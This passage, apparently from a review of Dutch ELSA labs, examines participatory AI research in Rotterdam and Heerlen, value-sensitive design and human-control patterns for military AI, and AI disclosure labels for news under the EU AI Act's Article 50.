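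Residents had reasons for distrust. The municipality had left old problems in public space unsolved, and the childcare benefits scandal, in which the government wrongly pursued thousands of families for fraud, had hit Rotterdam South disproportionately. Academics had added to the distrust through what van Iersel and colleagues call "drive-by" research, in which researchers arrive, collect their data and leave, often without any benefit to the community. Many residents had taken part in studies and never seen the results. Research can also harm a neighbourhood by worsening its reputation, so residents who decline an interview may be acting sensibly.

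The researchers reached residents through people the residents already knew, such as the leader of a neighbourhood watch group and the "city marine", an official who connects residents with the municipality. These contacts warned against asking for data straight away, so the researchers started by "giving back". They picked up litter, walked with the neighbourhood watch, went to meetings and baked cakes.

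They held two workshops only after this, for 12 and 18 residents and secondary-school students. They adapted photovoice, a method from 1990s China in which women farm workers photographed their health and economic problems to influence policy. Participants sent in photos of what they liked and disliked about the area, discussed them, and used ChatGPT to create pictures of an ideal Lombardijen. A follow-up in January 2025 brought in 24 decision-makers from the municipality, social housing and elsewhere. The final workshop was a walk through the neighbourhood with residents and municipal staff, followed by a discussion of what to do about litter and greenery.

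The residents chose to focus on litter and greenery, which they saw as important to feeling safe. The researchers had come to study AI and public safety, but the area had little AI apart from smart doorbells, although ordinary public cameras were common. To their credit, they followed the residents' lead. They still needed answers to their own questions, so they also interviewed people about AI-powered cameras, and in this part of the project residents were again supplying information. Van Iersel and colleagues acknowledge that these interviews had very little to do with the residents' problems, and that people seem to have agreed to them out of trust and reciprocity.

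Many of them said they could have a stronger moral view on smart cameras but did not bother, because technologists and officials would install whatever they wanted anyway. Gabriele Jacobs, who leads AI-MAPS, describes a similar lesson for the whole lab, which first concentrated on trust in AI itself but found that worries about AI reflected wider tensions, such as those over trust in government and companies (Jacobs, in *Fresh Perspectives from AI-MAPS' Growing Learning Community*). Making cameras more transparent will do little for people who expect the municipality to ignore their opinions of them.

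### What residents gained, and what failed

Some of the gains were practical knowledge. Residents were often disappointed to learn that public cameras are not always watched live, and that the footage cannot be used to punish every kind of nuisance. They also discussed video doorbells, which are allowed to film only private property. Many record the street too, and the police routinely ask for the footage, so neighbours who object can do little about it.

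The researchers could also take complaints to the institutions and explain who was responsible for what, which was often unclear. For example, a bicycle left against the wall of a housing block may be on public ground, so the housing corporation and the municipality can each say the other is responsible and leave it there.

The ChatGPT sessions taught people something about AI, partly because the results were poor. The pictures of an ideal Lombardijen tended to look American, which led to a conversation about training data. When carbon emissions came up, one resident looked at the laptop and asked where the emission was, and the researchers explained about data centres. Most residents were proud of the pictures and photographed them to show at home. Images also suited people less used to phrasing complaints in the language policymakers expect, and photos gave them some proof that the problem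 existed.

But Van Iersel and colleagues concede that their research brought no effective change to the neighbourhood. Their proposals were modest, yet both officials and residents doubted that they were feasible or affordable. One resident phoned the researchers to say that the result would be "another report that ends up in a drawer at city hall", and that the money for their salaries would do more good if it went directly to the neighbourhood.

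The residents also worked for free, while officials and researchers attended during paid hours. One resident pointed this out on leaving: "you are paid for this time, but I am not". The researchers had volunteered to pick litter and offered lunch, but they now think paying residents should be a basic condition. They also admit that their volunteering served the research, so it could look more like a transaction than a relationship.

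The researchers were also troubled by their own use of ChatGPT. Residents felt that technology would enter their lives whatever they thought of it, and the researchers had introduced more of it. Its environmental costs also conflicted with the residents' love of greenery. Next time, the researchers would consider using arts and crafts. This seems right for making pictures, although it would not have taught the useful lesson of how badly an AI system can get a Rotterdam street wrong.

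From this, van Iersel and colleagues derive the idea of "situated responsibility". Researchers have to keep asking when their presence becomes another way of taking from a community, and when their absence would add to its neglect. The answer depends on the place, its history and the researchers' power there. As well as avoiding harm, they should try to create something valuable that the neighbourhood wants. In Lombardijen, the team introduced residents to the researchers who would continue the work on greenery, and shared findings with other academics so that residents would not face the same questions again. The team also planned to return and scatter wildflower seeds.

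It is a good description of the dilemma, but it leaves researchers to judge their own conduct. Residents could more easily hold them to specific commitments, such as payment. Paying residents would make the exchange fairer but would not give them more influence. To give them that, an official with a budget would have to promise in advance to answer their proposals and give reasons for any refusal. The researchers said openly that they could not promise policy change, and they mention no AI system in Lombardijen that was awaiting a decision at the time. Residents therefore had no decision about AI to influence, although they helped choose the subject and produce the knowledge, which is more than consultation. The institutions have been quicker to take up ELSA. According to Van Iersel and colleagues, the Dutch police announced in 2025 that they would build it into their governance of AI.

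### Social labs and cultural probes in Heerlen

The Poverty and Debt lab in Heerlen starts from a social problem and considers technology only later, if at all. In its social labs, the four groups of the quadruple helix identify a problem that people in poverty face, look for obstacles, and propose solutions. They then test an idea in a small pilot in a real setting, evaluate it, and use what they have learned in another round.

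Timmermans, Blok and colleagues (2020), in *Social labs as an inclusive methodology to implement and study social change*, explain how a social lab differs from a living lab. Most living labs still revolve around technology, and any outsiders they include are usually its end users. A social lab aims at social change and involves a wider range of people with an interest in the problem. It has no fixed plan or list of deliverables, so participants can change direction when they learn something new. In principle, this gives citizens more room to influence the work, because the important choices are still open when they arrive.

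People in debt may not want to discuss it in a workshop, however, so Steffi Kohl, a researcher at Zuyd University of Applied Sciences, uses creative assignments known as cultural probes, which she hopes avoid some of the stigma of a conventional interview. Citizens and community organisations help to design the probes and interpret the results. By helping with the interpretation, citizens can change what the pilot tries to do instead of only supplying information. For example, if someone photographs a pile of unopened letters, a researcher might see carelessness and propose a reminder app, while someone who has been in debt might see fear and propose fewer letters.

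The lab also works on early warning systems in which organisations share data through privacy-enhancing technologies. One of these, secure multi-party computation, lets organisations calculate a joint result without showing one another their records. Even with this protection, the lab still has to find out whether people with money problems want such a system.

The lab learned that asking such questions too early can hinder innovation, but it also advises spotting ethical, legal and societal issues early and continuing to assess them. Its researchers try to reconcile the two through "ELSA-by-design", the subject of *Navigating many voices* (2025) by Cassy Juhasz and three colleagues. The researchers treat ethics as a series of experiments. In each one, a project team uses an ELSA tool, discusses what happened, and then revises both the tool and the project before continuing.

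Postponing a question works well when the answer depends on seeing something concrete, such as whether a warning message sounds helpful or threatening. It works less well for the question of whether organisations should combine people's data at all, because a pilot with real data would already have done so. Developers can also say "too early" when they would prefer not to answer. In 2024 the poverty lab was developing a governance structure to secure its method, which would be more useful if it gave people in poverty some say over which questions can wait.

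Juhasz and Kohl hope the work will influence policy and make a tangible difference to people in Heerlen. In the 2024 magazine they describe how citizens are to take part, but give no example of a pilot that changed because of them. The design offers citizens more than the protest interviews in The Hague did, but Lombardijen shows that workshops can go well without having any effect outside them.

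### How virtual can a living lab be?

Some of the most important effects of AI are invisible where people use it. A resident can see a camera but not the power station, the mine or the badly paid worker who labelled the training data. Van der Horst, Overdiek and Harbers (2024), in *Bridging multi-stakeholder dialogue about AI systems in the lab*, a study from Rotterdam University of Applied Sciences, ask how virtual the dialogue in a lab can become. They want developers, policymakers and others to discuss these systemic issues together, which is difficult because the issues are intangible and involve so many parties.

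One answer is to give people something to hold or look at. *Unlocking the Potential of Living Labs* (Joore, Overdiek and colleagues, 2024), the closing chapter of the same book, concludes from the study that tangible objects can make difficult topics negotiable. The laptop in Lombardijen did this by accident when it prompted the question about carbon emissions.

Joore and colleagues think every lab is realistic in some respects and compromises in others, and that shutting out the real world for a while can be sensible. People need to feel safe enough to speak, and citizens often risk more than professionals do. Someone in debt, for instance, may not want to criticise an official who decides on their benefits, but might speak more openly away from the town hall or about a fictional case.

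A lab can therefore hold discussions away from the real setting, but it would lose a lot by never going there. In Scheveningen, salt and sand blurred the cameras, and it was hard to tell a fight from rough play. In Lombardijen, residents came to the workshops largely because they had already met the researchers picking up litter. An online meeting would not have revealed those difficulties or built that familiarity. Meeting online would not automatically give citizens more power either, since, as Joore and colleagues observe, labs often assume that shared enthusiasm will lead to good decisions and do not explain how they reach them.

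## From values and laws to design choices: the defence and media labs

To address unexplained decisions, the defence lab has designers record each decision and the reason for it, as part of its version of value-sensitive design. TNO leads the lab, which works on decision support for the military, non-lethal robots, and early warning of enemy attempts to manipulate how people think. The media lab in Amsterdam often starts from a law instead, especially the EU's rules on telling people when AI has produced what they read or watch. Both labs then have to turn a general requirement into something a developer can build.

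### Akrum's draft cycle

On 1 December 2022, all 22 labs met at their first national congress. Ivana Akrum, who was new to TNO, had thought that developing an "ELSA methodology" was the defence lab's own idea. Then she heard the poverty and debt lab present much the same plan. She concluded that every lab wanted such a method and that nobody there seemed to know how to produce one. Her own first attempt appeared in 4TU.Ethics' *In pursuit of the ELSA pathway* (2023), a blog post for the ethics centre of the Dutch technical universities. It is a cycle with six steps:

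1. Identify the values that matter, through existing frameworks, interviews, workshops or observation.
2. Translate the values into norms, and the norms into design requirements.
3. Assess the design's "hard" effects, which are measurable and direct, and its "soft" ones, which are harder to trace.
4. Redesign.
5. Build and deploy the system, while designers tell the builders which parts of the design are vital.
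6. Revisit the values regularly, and release a new version if they have shifted.

For a system that advises officers, a hard effect might be the number of false alarms, and a soft one might be that officers gradually stop trusting their own judgement. Akrum accepts that nobody can foresee every effect, but asks designers to think about the possible ones and adjust the design. For the first step, she wants the values of "the many and not the few", but adds that being inclusive does not mean inviting everyone.

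The cycle puts the assessment before anyone builds the system, so it relies on imagination rather than the trials in real settings that the labs' position paper called for. This is understandable in defence, since an army can't easily try out an unfinished system in a war.

### One value, two designs

The second step uses what designers call a values hierarchy, with values at the top, norms in the middle and requirements at the bottom. In a hypothetical example, not taken from the lab, two teams are designing a system that advises an officer on whether an approaching vehicle is a threat. They agree on the value and the norm but not on the requirements.

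| Level | First team | Second team |
|---|---|---|
| Value | Human control | Human control |
| Norm | The officer must be able to understand the advice and refuse it | The same |
| Requirement 1 | In a test, nine out of ten trained officers can give the main reason for the advice within 30 seconds | The officer records a judgement before seeing the advice |
| Requirement 2 | Nothing happens unless the officer confirms, and refusing takes one step | A second officer must agree before anyone acts on the advice |

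All four requirements serve the norm, and an evaluator could test each of them. The first team assumes that officers will refuse bad advice if they understand it. The second team worries that people defer to machines even when they understand them, and accepts some delay to prevent this. That delay could get people killed at a checkpoint where a car bomb may be seconds away, but the second design might be better for planning an operation for the following week.

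Akrum says that such a hierarchy has no correct answer, so she wants teams to document their choices and their reasons for them. If officers in a trial understood the advice perfectly and still accepted every mistake in it, a reviewer could use this record to see that the first team's assumption was wrong. Without the record, the reviewer would see only that the system had passed its tests. The record does not show which design is right, and outsiders can use it only if the army lets them read it.

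### Who should make the choices

Akrum's TNO colleagues Heijnen, Schoonderwoerd and others (2024) propose a separate, more elaborate method in *A Socio-Technical Feedback Loop for Responsible Military AI Life-Cycles*. It has four connected loops: governance, design, development and operation. Laws and principles constrain the design, the design constrains the developers, and experience in the field can lead to changes in any of the other loops, including changes to the rules.

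The example is a military base in a city where attackers drive cars full of explosives at the gate. The commander has installed remotely activated guns, which a human guard can order to fire at a vehicle. The guard may misidentify a car, and the guns may hit bystanders. Before anyone uses the guns, a legal review leads to requirements for the guard's screen and for what happens if the system fails. The army also trains the guards. Afterwards, it monitors incidents and uses them to improve the training, the design or even the ethical guidelines.

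Heijnen and colleagues consider two parts of the design loop especially difficult: choosing whom to involve, and making values specific enough to build into a system. If a system has to warn its operator of danger, for instance, someone must define what safety means and how the system can assess it. They insist that developers should not make this kind of choice while writing the software. Yet in their own list of methods, AI engineers choose the images of "hostile vehicles" from which a system learns. In the example, the attackers disguise their cars as civilian traffic, so whoever decides what a hostile vehicle looks like also partly decides which civilians to put at risk. That decision belongs in the design loop, with a written justification.

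The list also includes measures outside the software, such as a ban on using a system in cities, or a fence around the area where it works, which may protect bystanders better than a more ethical algorithm would. Heijnen and colleagues also identify a neglected stage between development and use, when soldiers configure a system for a particular mission, and say that it lacks methods. In 2024 they were still testing and refining the four loops on realistic cases.

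### Patterns for people and machines

The defence lab is studying team design patterns so that designers do not have to start from the values every time. These patterns are reusable descriptions of the roles and responsibilities of people and AI systems in a shared task. In the Netherlands AI Coalition's 2024 magazine, Akrum and Marlijn Heijnen show a pattern whose steps include monitoring the environment, giving advice, explaining it, monitoring the response and making the decision. If designers assign the explanation to the machine and the decision to an officer, they can see that the officer needs enough time between the two steps.

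*Team Design Patterns for Meaningful Human Control in Responsible Military Artificial Intelligence* (van Diggelen, Boshuijzen-van Burken and Abbass, 2024) provides the most detailed set, with five patterns that differ in what they require of the people in control. Jurriaan van Diggelen, who works at TNO, also co-wrote the study of the four loops.

| Pattern | How people control the system | What they need | Example |
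|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time | One person steers or supervises it | An accurate picture of the situation | A small reconnaissance drone |
| Distributed real-time | A team shares the control | A picture that is complete when the team combines its knowledge | The Reaper, a large armed drone |
| Prior | Someone gives exact instructions beforehand | The ability to anticipate what it will meet | The Harpy, which searches for a type of radar for two hours and attacks it |
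| Goal-based | Someone sets a goal and the system chooses how to reach it | Anticipation, plus an understanding of how the system behaves | Fictional drones that hunt people from a photograph |
| Human-machine teaming | People and machines coordinate when necessary | Justified trust in the machine | Soldiers and robots searching a house |

In the prior pattern, the operator makes the moral decision in advance, and control can easily be lost. For example, an operator at a base programs a drone to photograph a village at low altitude, on a route that avoids its sacred buildings. This works as long as the village is as expected. If the drone flies over a funeral procession, for which it has no instructions, the operator may no longer have meaningful control, even though the drone is flying exactly as programmed. Van Diggelen and colleagues think the operator has no meaningful control over the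 drones that hunt a target from a photograph, because no operator could predict how they would treat lookalikes or a target in a crowd.

They advise designers to use the more complex patterns only for a compelling reason, such as speed, radio silence, poor communications or many machines. The advice is sensible, but an army at war will often have at least one of these reasons.

The patterns are still largely theoretical. Van Diggelen and colleagues note that their design options allow 27 combinations, call their choice of five "somewhat arbitrary", and leave experiments to later research. In 2024 they judged that AI was not yet ready for the fifth pattern, but that may already be out of date. Akrum and Heijnen said they aimed to deliver validated patterns, but no military trial of them appears to have been published since.

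The lab has also produced a report on design methods for military AI, which had reached version 1.1 by the time of the 2024 magazine. Overall, the lab found that different methods suit different stages, and it was still asking how to get from legislation to design requirements, and from those to military doctrine and training. According to *ELSA Lab Defence*, a page by the Dutch security think tank HCSS, the lab wants product specifications and procurement to include ethical, legal and societal factors. Purchasing may give the lab the most leverage, because suppliers would find a contract requirement harder to ignore than a workshop.

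### From Article 50 to a label

One of the media lab's requirements is already law. Article 50 of the EU's AI Act obliges organisations to disclose deepfakes, and also AI-generated text that informs the public about matters of public interest. Such text needs no disclosure if a person has reviewed it and someone holds editorial responsibility. The Act does not define what a good disclosure looks like.

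The lab began by examining the legal text. For *Transparent AI Disclosure Obligations* (El Ali, Puttur Venkatraj and colleagues, 2024), 16 researchers, designers and engineers went through the relevant clauses (Article 52 at the time), asking who, what, when, where, why and how. They came up with 149 questions, which suggests how much the law leaves to designers. In a separate study, *AI-generated journalism*, Piasecki, Morosoli and colleagues (2024) called for officials to consider the interests of news readers when filling in the details.

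The lab then held three focus groups with 21 Dutch citizens in June 2024, which Puttur Venkatraj, Morosoli and colleagues (2025) describe in *Understanding AI Disclosure Needs for News Production and Journalism*. A polling company had recruited the participants to vary in age, gender and education. They wrote down their concerns and ranked them together, then discussed six AI-generated news items on politics, sport and art, including one about President Zelensky and luxury yachts and another about volleyballs.

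The participants wanted to know what sources AI-generated content drew on. They agreed that news organisations should clearly label such content, but disagreed on how. One preferred a watermark that would survive printing, and another a pop-up like a cookie notice. A third said an icon was not enough for anyone who wanted to know how much of an article AI had written. When one participant doubted that a machine translation needed a label, another replied that it definitely did. As in the values hierarchy, people who shared a value and a norm wanted different requirements.

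Puttur Venkatraj and colleagues drew seven design considerations from the discussions, including source references, independent bodies to set standards, a seal of approval, and disclosures that depend on how sensitive the topic is. They also suggest giving readers control over what they see, but acknowledge that this could undermine standardisation. Source references are also complicated because, as one participant pointed out, an AI-written text might draw on a thousand articles.

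The most important result is that participants wanted both a human check and a label for AI-generated news. Article 50 makes an exception for reviewed text, so the check can replace the label. This could mislead readers. Earlier research cited in the study suggests that labelling some content makes people think the rest is authentic. Readers who get used to AI labels may therefore assume that a journalist wrote an unlabelled article when a journalist only approved it.

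Publishers have some reason to use the exception, since in several studies readers trusted news less when it carried an AI label, although in one study a list of sources offset the effect. Puttur Venkatraj and colleagues describe their sample as representative, which is too strong a claim for 21 people. They do acknowledge that opening with a question about concerns may have made the discussion more negative, and that people may behave differently when reading the news alone.

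In the 2024 magazine, Karthikeya Puttur Venkatraj planned to take the focus groups' findings into co-creation sessions, where media partners would help design and test prototypes. The 2025 study still lists co-design with media organisations, citizens and policymakers as future work. So far the lab has published good guidance for designing a label, but no label that it has tested with readers.

The AI Act's transparency rules in Article 50 apply from 2 August 2026, and much of their enforcement still seems to vary by country. *AI Transparency Project Description* (2026), published that month by the media research centre MJRC, sets out a plan to record whether each country has designated an authority, issued guidance on Article 50 and given the public a way to complain. The centre will also look at who follows the EU's code of practice on AI-generated content. In *Who has to say it was AI?*,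 MJRC plans to ask newsrooms when they think the exception for human-reviewed text applies, which will depend largely on whether they count a quick glance as a review.

### Inside the BBC

At the BBC, the British public broadcaster, the media lab studied what happens to principles inside an organisation. Hannes Cools looked at transparency and Anna Schjøtt Hansen at how staff made decisions about AI. They observed people at work, interviewed them, and held three workshops where staff discussed the first findings and helped develop solutions. In April 2024 they presented two internal reports to those involved.

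The transparency results are public. *Navigating the responsible AI landscape* (Cools, 2025) draws on 22 interviews from late 2023 and a workshop with six participants. Cools worked with the BBC's responsible innovation team and found his first interviewees through one main contact there. This gave him good access but also gave the BBC some influence over whom he met.

His findings are critical all the same. The BBC had published principles for machine learning in 2019, but departments interpreted and applied them differently, and it was not clear which department was responsible for what. If a viewer asked why the BBC's app had recommended a programme, for example, the data scientist who could explain the algorithm, the editor responsible for the programme and the lawyer who had approved the use of data might each assume that someone else would reply. In the 2024 magazine, Cools also mentions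 "decision asymmetries", presumably meaning that some people had much more say than others.

There is little evidence that practice changed. Schjøtt Hansen said that the workshops were immediately valuable because staff reflected on their work, and that the reports would support future practice. Neither researcher named a decision that the BBC made differently. The BBC has since written guidance for staff on generative AI and given an internal steering group oversight of it, according to Broadcast's *Corporation AI leads lift the lid on soon-to-be-published guidance*. Broadcast does not connect the steering group to the lab, though such a group might well help with unclear responsibilities. Cools had also left generative AI out of his study, because the BBC did not allow staff to use tools such as ChatGPT at the time.

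### Whose values count, and who can object

A lab that works with an army or a broadcaster mostly meets people who share that organisation's aims. The BBC study relied on staff and did not include the viewers whom transparency should serve. The media lab partly made up for this by holding focus groups with Dutch news readers.

The gap is wider in defence. The lab studies what Dutch society and military personnel think of military AI, and in 2023 it held workshops at a NATO event in London and a conference in The Hague that included civil society. But the people living near the gate in the car-bomb example would be foreign civilians. Heijnen and colleagues call citizens in a mission area an "unaccustomed" group of stakeholders and hope to learn how to involve them. They also warn that some stakeholders may fear co-optation, which would be reasonable for a humanitarian organisation that needs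 the trust of both sides in a conflict. *Conflict Contestable Military AI* makes the related criticism that most approaches to military AI ethics consider only the side deploying it.

Contestability by design would change the earlier example of the officer and the vehicle by giving the people affected a way to object. Both teams gave officers the power to refuse advice, but a button on a screen could not give the driver that power. The teams could require the system to store its advice, the evidence and the officer's response, so that an investigator could reconstruct a mistaken attack. The army would also need to let survivors or relatives complain to someone outside the chain of command who could suspend the system. These measures would come too late to help the driver, but they might protect other drivers in future.

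News organisations could do this much more easily. Readers learn from a label that AI was involved, but not how to object to a false sentence or a misleading picture. The label could link to a form that goes to an editor with the authority to correct the article, who could then publish the outcome. Cools includes a similar channel in his framework for transparency, so that staff and audiences can report problems and ask questions about an algorithm. The BBC would first have to decide who answers these reports and questions.
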